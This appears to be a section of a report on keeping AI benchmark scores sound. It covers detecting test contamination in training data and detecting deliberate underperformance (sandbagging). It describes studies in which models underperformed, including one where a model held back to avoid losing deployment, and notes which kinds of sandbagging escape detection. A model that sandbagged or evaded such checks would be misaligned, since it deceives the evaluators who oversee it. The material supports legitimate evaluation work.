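Each developer may enter three versions of a model in total. If all three versions have a true accuracy of 80%, luck adds at most about 1 point to the best score on 1,000 items. A limit of three versions at a time would still let a developer test 27 in nine rounds. Versions entered by subsidiaries or under code names count towards the same total. The keeper returns one overall score per version, with no breakdown by subject or item, and publishes the number of versions tested with the result.

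**Data-retention terms.** Before any item leaves the machines of the test's keeper, the company running the model should agree in writing not to train on the items, not to let its staff read them, and to delete them by a set date. The agreement should also address copies the company keeps to monitor for misuse. The keeper can't verify any of this, so it should record which items it sent to which company and when, to help narrow down the source of a later leak. It should treat items it has sent out as less secret than the rest, as ARC Prize does with its semi-private tasks.

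**Web access.** The model has no web access unless the task requires it. The keeper can avoid Poolside's conflict with the harness by installing all the software and then disconnecting the machine before the model starts. If a task needs particular pages, the keeper can save copies and serve them locally. A list of blocked sites is the weakest option because it blocks only the leaks that someone has already found. When the list grows, the keeper needs to rerun earlier models with the longer list, or those models keep an advantage over later ones.

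A judge model reads the transcript of every successful run for signs of copying, and people check the ones it flags. The test's keeper reruns confirmed cases with the leak closed. People should also read a random sample of the runs that the judge passed. If they read 60 and find no copying, the rate among all the runs it passed is probably below 5%. Poolside published the transcripts of all the final test runs for its model Laguna S 2.1, so anyone can look for copying that the company missed. A keeper of hidden items can't publish transcripts while the test is in use, but can let an outside reader see them under a confidentiality agreement.

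**A reserve set.** The keeper in this example would use its reserve set only once, on a version that the developer has already chosen. A clearly lower score on the reserve than on the working set suggests selection gain or a leak. With 1,000 items in one set, 500 in the other and a true accuracy of about 80%, the keeper has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of roughly 6 points. The keeper then needs a new reserve for the next round. Kaggle runs its contests in a similar way. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), it scores every submission on a public and a private leaderboard, each with its own test data, and hides the private scores while the contest is running.

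**The test retires on a fixed date** or after a fixed number of submissions, whichever comes first. Without such a rule, a test tends to stay in use until the damage is obvious. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, an earlier test of the same kind as SWE-Bench Pro, in August 2024 and gave it up in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the test was increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Less than three months later, Poolside described the leftover version history in SWE-Bench Pro. Setting the date in advance also protects the keeper from the suspicion that it retired a test because it disliked the latest result. Scale AI made a promise of this kind for GSM1k. Before the old test closes, the keeper should run several models on both it and its successor so that readers can compare scores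 between the two.

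## Finding traces of the test in the training data or the model

To check whether the scores already published on a retired test were sound, an evaluator can search the training data for the test's items or look for signs that the model was trained on them. The choice of method depends mostly on what the evaluator can access. A developer can search its own training data, and outsiders can search it too if the developer publishes it. Outsiders found the leak in Soofi S this way. Anyone who downloads an open model can calculate the probability it assigns to a given text and record its internal activity. With most commercial models, an outsider can only send questions and read the answers.

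All these methods look for exposure to the test, and none of them measures the exposure gain.

### Searching the training data

The simplest search is for runs of words that a test item shares with the training data. The evaluator picks a length, such as ten words, and reports the share of items with at least one match. *Excess Separability*, an August 2026 paper on detection methods, notes that two well-known searches of this kind used different lengths and different rules for cleaning up the text, so their results aren't directly comparable.

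In the made-up problem about Maya's pencils, a ten-word search would find the version with new numbers, because it ends with the same eleven words as the original, from "pencils to her brother" onwards. A memorized answer would be wrong for that version. The search would miss the reworded version, where a memorized answer would be right, because it never shares more than two words in a row with the original.

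The evaluator can catch rewordings by searching the training data for passages close in meaning to the test questions and having a language model judge the closest matches, as in the study of soft contamination. The search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small language model calculates for each passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Ulurmak and Kurban say the method is expensive and depends on the judging model.

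Even a judge with a small error rate can flag many clean items as leaked. Suppose the search retrieves 100 unrelated passages for each item and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of them. If the errors are independent, 63% of the clean items will get at least one false match. People should therefore read a random sample of the accepted matches. The evaluator can also estimate how many leaks the search misses by adding known rewordings to the data and counting how many the search finds.

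A search that finds no test material rules it out only in the data searched. For example, if the model learned test answers by training on another model's output, the search won't reveal them unless it includes that output.

### Whether the model prefers the published order

An evaluator who can't see the training data can still check whether a model trained on a test by using the order of the items in the test's file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. A model that was trained on the file may assign it a higher probability because it has learned which item follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) based a statistical test on this difference in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

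The evaluator joins the items in their published order and calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, then does the same for *m* random shuffles. If *k* of the shuffles are more probable than the published order, the p-value is

p = (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

When the published order beats all 99 shuffles, p is 1/100. A clean model would produce a result this extreme only once in 100 tests. The p-value can't fall below 1/(*m* + 1), so very strong evidence requires a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into about 50 consecutive pieces and shuffle the items within each piece. For each piece, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is greater than zero.

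They tested this by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets of about 1,000 items each, including each set between 1 and 100 times. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes a set that appeared only twice. For one set the p-value was about 2 in 100 billion, and the simpler version would have needed about 100 billion shuffles to reach it. They also audited four public models of the time and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

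The ordering test's great advantage, a known rate of false alarms, holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If a team sorts its items by subject, similar items sit next to each other, and a model that never trained on the test may still assign that order a higher probability than a random one. Oren and colleagues avoided this by shuffling their test sets before training on them, and test creators can do the same before publishing. For a test that is already published, the evaluator can limit the shuffling to items within the same subject.

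The test also misses any leak that doesn't preserve the order. *Excess Separability* lists paraphrases, files in a different format and items that arrive one at a time as examples. The test would have missed the reworded and shuffled items in the Soofi S data. Developers also commonly shuffle post-training data, so the ordering test is better suited to detecting accidental copies of whole files in pretraining text.

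### How probable the model finds each item

Membership inference means working out whether a text was in a model's training data. One common method, Min-K% Prob, relies on models usually assigning a higher probability to text they were trained on. The evaluator calculates the probability of every token given the tokens before it, keeps the *k*% with the lowest probability, and averages their logarithms. For a 50-token question and *k* = 20, the evaluator averages over the ten least probable tokens. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens with very low probability, while a memorized text contains fewer.

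Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen seen text a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen text. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

The AUC of Min-K% Prob depends heavily on what it is used to tell apart. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.5% for separating whole collections of training text from collections published later. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports about 73% for separating the half of a test's questions that a model had just trained on from the other half. *DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports lower values, between 34% and 58%, when the developer had trained on reworded or altered versions of the items. *Excess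 Separability* quotes AUCs of 47.5% and 49.6%, no better than guessing, for test items that appeared once or twice in the pretraining text of models that Oren and colleagues had contaminated on purpose.

Even 73% is too low to judge whether a particular item was in the training data. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen items catches only about 22% of the seen ones.

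The most favorable results may also have little to do with what the model memorized. WikiMIA, a common test set for these detectors, compares Wikipedia texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it, and the two groups differ in topic and vocabulary. In *Excess Separability*, a classifier that never queried the model sorted 86% of the WikiMIA texts into the correct group. When the comparison texts came from the same collection as the training texts, the same kind of classifier did no better than chance. A detector could therefore score well on WikiMIA entirely because of differences between the texts.

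An evaluator can get more from a weak signal by testing whole sets of questions. Suppose a detector has an AUC of only 55%. It is nearly useless for a single question, but with 500 leaked and 500 unseen questions, the average scores would differ by about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The unseen questions have to be just like the leaked ones, so they should come from the hidden set of a test that its creators split at random.

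### Whether examples from the test help or hurt

Zawalski and colleagues at Nvidia propose CoDeC, a method that needs no comparison set. It uses the fact that a model usually predicts a text better after reading a similar one. If a model has already trained on a test, another item from that test gives it little new information and can disturb what it has memorized.

For each item *x*, the evaluator calculates the average log-probability of its tokens twice, once on its own and once after another item from the same test:

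Δ(*x*) = log-probability with the extra item − log-probability without it

The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ is negative, meaning the extra item made the prediction worse. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, usually because they resemble the training data or because their items are so varied that one doesn't help predict another. The method needs only about 100 items, although a score of 80% from 100 items has a margin of error of 8 points.

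In the main experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods. As with WikiMIA, this result needs some caution because the two groups differed in more than exposure. The seen texts were parts of the models' training collections, while the unseen texts included news and benchmarks published later. The researchers avoided this problem in a second experiment by fine-tuning four models on individual datasets, some of which the models hadn't seen before. The score for the dataset used in fine-tuning rose above 90% every time.

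CoDeC can't show that a model was trained on the test's own items. After fine-tuning on MMLU, a model also got a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had never seen. A developer who trains a model only on a test's permitted training split could therefore also get a high score. Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score doesn't prove the dataset was in the training data. They recommend comparing several models on the same test, because a score far above those of similar models is more informative than one that is high for all of them.

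They also applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models. Most scored well below the warning level on common benchmarks, and the largest models generally scored very low. The researchers suggest that larger models rely less on memorization. Larger models may also learn more from an extra example, which would lower their CoDeC scores even if the test was in their training data.

### Reinforcement learning can hide the evidence

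Developers now train most leading models with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. The model writes several answers to a question, software scores them, and the training makes the better answers more likely. Wang and colleagues tested how this affects ten detection methods. They leaked a random half of each of six mathematics and science tests during fine-tuning, then applied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

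| Model and training | No leak | Leak during fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 38.4 | 47.2 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, then GRPO on clean questions | 40.5 | 45.6 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 33.3 | 40.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, then GRPO on clean questions | 35.4 | 41.7 | 6.3 |

Before GRPO, the better detectors worked fairly well on the Qwen model. Min-K% Prob and two similar methods had an AUC of about 73%, and LiRA, which assumes knowledge of the kind of data the developer trained on, reached 89%. Their accuracy fell after GRPO and kept falling as training continued. Most of the inflation remained, so the models still retained the leaked material, but they had become more confident in all their answers, and the difference in probability between leaked and unleaked questions had shrunk. Wang and colleagues expect longer training to reduce the detectors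 to guessing, but their longest run was much shorter than those used to train advanced reasoning models.

The researchers traced the effect to one part of the algorithm. At each step, this part compares a token's new probability with its probability under the version of the model that wrote the answer, and limits how much training can respond to large changes. A simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct answers left the evidence intact, but adding the comparison and the limit to it made detection harder again. Many forms of reinforcement learning include both, so ordinary post-training could hide an accidental leak.

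In another experiment, Wang and colleagues leaked questions with step-by-step solutions to models that had already finished their reasoning training. Scores rose a lot, but nearly all the detectors performed close to chance, even when the models had no further training after the leak. The models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, as the soft contamination results on MuSR would suggest. This leaves little difference for a detector to find when it compares the leaked and unleaked halves.

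CoDeC wasn't among the ten methods. It might still react to such a leak, because it scores a whole test instead of comparing two halves. If it did, the evaluator would have to work out whether the model had trained on the test's own items or on similar ones.

### Looking inside the model

Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A researcher can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to separate suspect items from comparison items by their activations. If the probe succeeds, the model represents the two groups differently, and one possible reason is that the model has memorized one of them. An earlier probe reached an AUC of 69.8% on WikiMIA, but only 54.0% and 51.9% on models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated with one or two copies of a test.

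The author of *Excess Separability* tried to build a probe that responds to memory alone. The probe reads the activations at the end of the question, before the answer, because otherwise it might detect that the model knows the answer. A separate classifier uses features such as text length, punctuation and letter sequences. If it can tell the two groups apart, the evaluator issues no verdict. The evaluator also divides the comparison items into two halves that differ on the surface and measures how well the probe separates those. The final statistic is

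T = Σ *w*ₗ(*a*ₗ − *b*ₗ).

Here *a*ₗ is the probe's accuracy at layer *l* in telling suspect items from comparison items, and *b*ₗ is its accuracy in telling one half of the comparison items from the other. The weights *w*ₗ sum to zero and increase from early layers to late ones, so *T* is positive if the separation grows through the network more than surface differences would explain. To get a p-value, the evaluator retrains the probe many times with the labels shuffled.

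Without the controls, the probe's best advantage over a surface classifier is an unreliable sign of contamination. In simulations with no contamination, it raised a false alarm in 3% to 99% of cases, depending on how many features the surface classifier had.

The corrected method hasn't detected anything on real models yet. The author applied it to models from Oren and colleagues whose training data contained 7 or 50 copies of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Only one of four comparisons was significant (p = 0.0075), and it came from the model with 7 copies, although 50 copies should leave a stronger trace. The correction *b*ₗ also depended on a random split of the comparison items. When the author allowed for that, p rose to 0.0745 and the result was inconclusive. By contrast, the ordering test gives overwhelming evidence at 50 copies. This is a small study by a single author,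 and the trace may have been too weak for the method to find. For now, probes are a research topic and not a practical way to audit a model.

### Evidence from the answers

Liang and colleagues designed DVD to detect leaks of reworded items. The evaluator has the model answer a question 50 times with some randomness. For each answer, the evaluator adds up the log-probabilities of the 20 least probable tokens and divides the sum by the answer's length. The DVD score is the variance of these 50 values. The idea is that a contaminated model sometimes follows a memorized solution and sometimes works the problem out, so its score should be higher.

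Ulurmak and Kurban list DVD as a method for models that an evaluator can reach only through a service that answers prompts. But it works only if the service also returns the probability of each token, and many do not. Its AUC was between 67% and 77% on models that Liang and colleagues had fine-tuned on variants of test items. Some of those variants had new numbers, so they count as altered items here. On one of the two tests, several rival detectors scored well below 50%, which means they tended to rate clean items as more likely to be leaked than the leaked ones. The two sets of items may therefore have differed in some other way, and DVD could have benefited from that too. DVD's AUC also depends on the choice of 20 tokens. In one trial it ranged from 58% to 75% as that number changed. Open-ended questions produce more varied answers, so DVD scores from different kinds of task can't be compared.

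CDD needs only the model's answers. It measures how closely randomly sampled answers resemble the model's most probable one, on the theory that a memorized solution comes out nearly the same each time. On the reworded and altered leaks in the DVD study, its AUC was between 49% and 60%. ConStat also works without access to probabilities. It compares a model's scores on two tests, but a gap between the scores can have several causes.

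A more direct approach is to give the model the first half of an item, ask for the rest, and measure how much of the missing text it reproduces. With multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. This works only if the missing part is hard to guess. The pencil problem would be a poor choice, since its wrong options (20, 36 and 44) all come from obvious mistakes with the numbers 3, 12 and 8. The evaluator should also try this on unpublished items, to see how often a model guesses correctly without having read them.

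Long, exact recall of test text is strong evidence of contamination, but a lack of recall does little to rule it out. Zawalski and colleagues note that methods of this kind often miss contamination. Post-training can also make a model less likely to recite text it has memorized.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that relied on models' recall. The benchmark has 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 public Python projects, and software tests hidden from the model check its solutions. The original fixes are public, and many developers train models on the projects' code.

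The company first noticed a problem in its own model GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the software tests required a setting called edit_only, which the bug report didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned this setting and the version of the software that introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had access to the original repair and had 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. When the rating was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its prompts. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the bug report for at least some tasks.

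Some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. Gemini received only a task's identification number and returned the corrected line of code with its position in the file, which is very hard to explain without exposure to the test. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, but the repair had deleted that comment, so the model could have learned it from an older copy of the program without seeing the repair. GPT-5.2 received a hint that contained most of the bug report and suggested most of the solution, though the model added one detail that the hint lacked, a check for a missing password.

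The audit is good evidence that these models had trained on some of the solutions. OpenAI did not say what share of tasks had strong evidence and described no trial on unpublished tasks, so nobody can calculate from the audit how much the scores were inflated.

The audit's other main finding, which is a separate problem, was that many software tests were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the software tests rejected correct solutions over details such as the name of a function. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other faults. These percentages apply only to the tasks that o3 failed to solve consistently, not to all 500.

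Faulty tests lower a model's score, but contamination can offset this, because a model that remembers the original repair can meet a requirement that the task description leaves out. If no model could solve the 82 faulty tasks without such knowledge, an unexposed model could score at most 83.6%. A much higher score would be a reason to suspect exposure, although a model can sometimes guess an unstated name from the project's conventions. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. On other tests, a model that often gives the same wrong answer as the key has probably seen the key, unless the error is one that people commonly make.

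OpenAI also tried its recall method on SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases, none with a complete repair. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of that test in July 2026 because about 30% of the public tasks turned out to be broken. OpenAI didn't publish which tasks were broken, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores without them. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now add footnotes about possible memorization to some of their coding scores. These warnings are useful, but readers need a second score that excludes the flagged tasks to know how much those tasks affect the result.

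### Marker strings

Test creators can make exposure much easier to prove by putting a marker string, often called a canary string, in every file of a test before publishing it. The string is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. An evaluator can ask a model to complete the string. The chance of guessing 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, is about 1 in 10³⁸.

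An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can also detect partial memorization. The test's creators generate 999 strings similar to the published one in advance and keep them private. If the model assigns the published string a higher probability than all 999 others, the p-value is 1/1,000, by the same reasoning as in the ordering test.

Adding a marker to a test that is already public doesn't help. *Excess Separability* says that BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, has a marker but that the well-known tests ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU don't. Markers also get lost when someone copies only the questions to a forum or rewrites them. A developer who wants to train on the test can delete the marker and keep the items. A model that can reproduce the marker may have been trained on a page that quotes it without the questions. The evaluator should therefore ask the model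 about the items too, with web search switched off.

A keeper who sends a hidden test to several companies can put a different marker string in each copy. If one of the markers later turns up in a model or on the web, the keeper knows which copy leaked.

### How often an accusation is right

A detector's error rates don't directly show how far to trust an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that 10% of all models are contaminated. An evaluator who tests 1,000 models will get these results:

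| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 models the detector flags, 90 are contaminated, so two in three flags are correct, even though it wrongly flags only 5% of clean models. If only 1% of models were contaminated, about 15% of flags would be correct, and if half were, about 95% would be.

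Nobody knows the true share of contaminated models, and it depends on what counts as contamination. Nearly every model's training data may include a few items from an old public test, but far fewer models may have trained on enough items to change their scores. The evaluator should say which kind of contamination the detector is meant to find.

A second alarm from an independent detector would raise the probability in the example from 67% to 97%. But two methods that both rely on token probabilities aren't independent, because an unusual writing style can distort the results of both. A search of the training data, or a marker string that the model reproduces from memory, would add much more evidence than a second method of this kind.

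A false alarm also becomes more likely when an evaluator checks many tests. If a clean model undergoes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. One correction is to divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of checks, which gives 0.0025. The simple ordering test then needs at least 399 shuffles per benchmark, because with fewer it can't produce a p-value that low.

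### Proof, suspicion and no finding

The table shows how much each kind of evidence can support.

| Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The training data contain test items with their answers | Proof of contamination |
| The model recites long passages that nobody could guess, and fails to do so for unpublished items | Proof that it trained on that text |
| The published order beats the shuffles at a threshold set in advance, and the order was random | Proof in the statistical sense, with a known risk of error |
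| The CoDeC score is above 80% and far above those of similar models | Suspicion, because practice on similar items has the same effect |
| Min-K% Prob or DVD gives a high score | Weak suspicion, and only if comparable unseen items score lower |
| The model does worse on a matched replacement | Suspicion, because the new items may be harder |
| No method raises an alarm | No finding |

Contamination doesn't prove cheating. The Soofi S leak was accidental, but an investigator who had only the model would have seen the same traces after a deliberate leak. The investigator would need internal messages, data-processing code or witnesses to establish intent. Suspicion usually justifies asking the developer to search its training data, or testing the model on new items, but not accusing anyone in public.

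A result of "no finding" doesn't show that a model is clean, though evaluators often report it as if it did. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend stating the result together with the method and the access behind it. It would help even more to state the smallest leak that the method could have caught. An evaluator can estimate this by adding 1, 2, 4, 8 and more copies of a random half of a test to the training data of a similar model, giving that model the same later training as the suspect, and recording how many copies it takes for the detector to work. The report could then say, for example, that the ordering test found nothing and would probably have caught ten copies of the original file. For a model that has gone through long reinforcement learning, the report may have to say that the available detectors wouldn't have caught even a large leak.

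## Detecting scores that are deliberately low

Hidden and reworded items reveal little about deliberately low scores, because a model that underperforms on a whole subject does equally badly on seen and unseen questions. Hidden items help only when a developer has trained the model to fail just the published questions. The model then keeps its ability on the others, so it scores higher on the hidden items than on the published ones.

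In every other case, the evaluator has to compare the score with what the model could have scored, which may be unknown. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives this as the reason sandbagging is hard to detect.

### Where a low score comes from

The most common cause of a low score is weak elicitation, which counts as sandbagging only if the developer does it on purpose. An outsider usually can't tell whether it was deliberate, but rerunning the test with a better harness corrects the score either way.

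A developer can also train a model to underperform. Researchers build such models as test cases, called password-locked models, which do badly unless the prompt contains a certain password. The password lets researchers check how much ability is hidden. Something similar could happen by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model may only suppress it.

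The third possibility is that a model underperforms although nobody trained or told it to. There is much less evidence for this. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. Cacioli (2026), summarising their work in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, writes that they also showed that a model or the people in charge of it could shape its scores almost at will. But at least some of those models had been told to answer wrongly.

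*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics, and that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it did without this warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. The researchers had not told it to fail, but they had supplied both the goal and the threat. The UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, as summarized in CMS's *New Frontier AI Trends Report released*, found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but found no evidence yet that they attempt it spontaneously.

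### Scoring below chance

Psychologists who suspect that a patient is faking a memory problem sometimes use questions with two possible answers. A patient who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing, so one who gets far fewer right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

The same reasoning applies to a multiple-choice test for a model. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing gives 50 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. Suppose a model gets 32 right. The probability of a result this low or lower by guessing is

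P(*X* ≤ 32) = Σ C(200, *i*) · 0.25^*i* · 0.75^(200 − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to 32.

The probability of getting 32 or fewer of the 200 questions right by guessing is about 0.0015, and the normal approximation gives about 0.002. We can also use the score to estimate how many answers the model is hiding. If it avoids the right answer on *a* questions and guesses on the rest, it will get (200 − *a*)/4 right on average. Setting this equal to 32 gives *a* = 72, so the model probably knows the answers to at least a third of the questions.

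The test is more sensitive when questions have fewer answer options. With 200 questions and a 1% significance level, a model has about an even chance of being detected if it avoids the correct answer on 34 two-option questions, 60 four-option questions or 100 ten-option questions.

An honest model can also score below chance. If it always picks A, and A is correct for only 32 of the 200 questions, it will get 32 right. Placing the correct answer equally often in each position prevents this. Questions about popular misconceptions are a harder problem, because a weak model may choose the misconception more often than it would by guessing. The evaluator should therefore give the same questions to a weaker model that has no reason to sandbag, for comparison. An error in the answer key or in the software that reads the model's answers can also produce a score below chance.

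The test's main weakness is that it catches only crude sandbagging. A model that could answer 160 of the 200 questions correctly will get about 50 right if it picks at random, and it will look as if it doesn't know the material. If it deliberately gets only 90 right, it will look mediocre.

### Small models that were told to underperform

In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), Cacioli, an independent researcher, tried the below-chance test on three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Cacioli told each model to underperform deliberately, then gave it 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

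Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Only Llama-3-8B clearly changed its behaviour, choosing option E or F 58% of the time regardless of the correct answer's position. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points, although it had been told to do badly.

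The test failed even though the small models could avoid correct answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3.0%. Apparently they didn't take a general request to underperform as a request to find the right answer and avoid it.

The preference for E could have come from the way the questions were built, so Cacioli's second study rotated the options, which changed the text at every position. Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it. It got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. A stricter check that Cacioli had specified in advance was inconclusive. Llama chose the same letter before and after the rotation on 37.3% of the questions, below the 50% threshold. The model kept its overall preference for certain positions but did not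 always choose them on the same questions.

An evaluator can measure such a preference with the normalized entropy of the chosen positions:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln *k*

Here *k* is the number of options and *p*ᵢ is the share of answers at position *i*. The value is 1 if the model uses all positions equally and 0 if it always picks the same one. For Llama, the value fell from 0.97 under normal instructions to 0.68 under instructions to underperform.

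A model with low entropy may still be reading the questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, gave two Llama models six instructions and measured both their entropy and whether they still did better on easy questions than on hard ones. When plainly instructed to underperform, both models concentrated their answers on a few positions but were still more accurate on easy questions. With a vaguer instruction, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 38.4% to 29.9%, but its entropy stayed at 0.92, high enough to pass the entropy check. The two measures led to different verdicts for half of the instructions, so an evaluator should use both. The evaluator has to estimate each question's difficulty from other models' results, because there is no honest score for the suspected model.

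Cacioli also checked for false alarms by telling both models to pick any option they liked, and then by giving them nonsense questions with real options. Their entropy stayed above the warning threshold of 0.90 in all four cases. Prompts without a question made both models repeat a single letter, but a real test always contains questions. Four cases are too few to show how often honest models would trigger a false alarm under other unusual instructions.

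A below-chance score is therefore evidence of deliberate underperformance, but an above-chance score gives almost no reassurance against it. A model that falls back on a favourite answer position scores closer to chance, but not below it. These results come from small 2024 models that answered without written reasoning. More capable models may be better at avoiding correct answers, which would make the below-chance test more useful, but they may also be better at failing only some of the questions.

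### Which questions the model fails

Two models with the same total score can fail very different questions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses this. It estimates a difficulty *b* for each question and an ability θ for each model, and gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a model with θ = 0.5 and two questions with *a* = 1.5, an easy one (*b* = −1) and a hard one (*b* = 2). The formula gives an 82% chance that the model passes the easy question and fails the hard one, and a chance of less than 1% that it does the opposite. A model that often does the opposite is either very unlucky or not answering in the normal way. A person-fit statistic measures this over the whole test. It takes the log-probability of the model's pattern of right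 and wrong answers, subtracts the value expected at its estimated ability, and divides by the standard deviation.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, set the statistic's threshold so that 10% of ordinary models were wrongly flagged. The statistic then detected 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour on one category of questions, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase set off the change. It detected only 35% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour on every question, because a uniform change can look like ordinary behaviour at a different level of ability.

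The researchers caught 84% of the uniform cases by comparing the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same model. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of cases of all kinds, though using both also gives a model whose scores are genuine two chances to be wrongly flagged. A newly released model may have no earlier estimate. Its developer could let the evaluator test versions saved during training to get one, but a developer who wants to hide an ability would have little reason to agree.

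These rates may not carry over to tests of ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used questions about harmful requests and told the models to be as cautious as possible, so the models were pretending to behave better than usual. The same arithmetic applies to a model that hides its knowledge of chemistry, but the researchers didn't test that. They also warn that models trained to sandbag may be harder to detect than models that follow a prompt.

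The order of a model's scores may also help reveal whether it is deliberately scoring low. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, modelled an agent that loses its chance of deployment if its total score on a danger test passes a limit. In one simulation with 50 tasks and a lenient limit, the best strategy was to score highly on roughly the first 5 to 10 tasks and then hold back. They propose a statistical test that uses only the sequence of scores, but they tried it only in simulation. An evaluator testing a real model should at least randomise the order of the questions, since otherwise scores might fall only because the later questions are harder.

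An evaluator who doesn't know what a model is capable of can also use questions the model has already answered correctly. *Propensities Please* asks such questions again but describes them as a test of dangerous abilities, after training the model on invented documents that make this description more believable. A drop in the score then shows that the model is willing to underperform, but not that it did so on any earlier test. The prompt in this experiment also told the model to underperform covertly, so a drop is not evidence that the model would sandbag without being told to.

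This comparison needs a control, because some of the first correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The evaluator should also repeat the questions under plain instructions, and compare the run presented as a danger test with that second plain run.

### Adding noise to the weights

An evaluator with access to a model's weights (its parameters) can try to disrupt sandbagging. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025), Tice, Kreer and colleagues added small random numbers from a normal distribution to the weights. This usually makes a model worse, but models that had been prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag sometimes improved considerably, apparently because the noise disrupted the sandbagging more than the underlying ability.

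The evaluator tests the model at several levels of noise and calculates the improvement ratio:

ξ = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

A ratio well above 1 is suspicious, but taking the highest of several scores inflates the ratio by chance. Suppose a model scores 40% on 100 questions and the evaluator tries ten noise levels that make no real difference. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about 47.5% on average, which gives a ratio of 1.19 even though the original score was not deliberately low. The evaluator can avoid this by using half of the questions to choose the noise level and the other half to measure the improvement.

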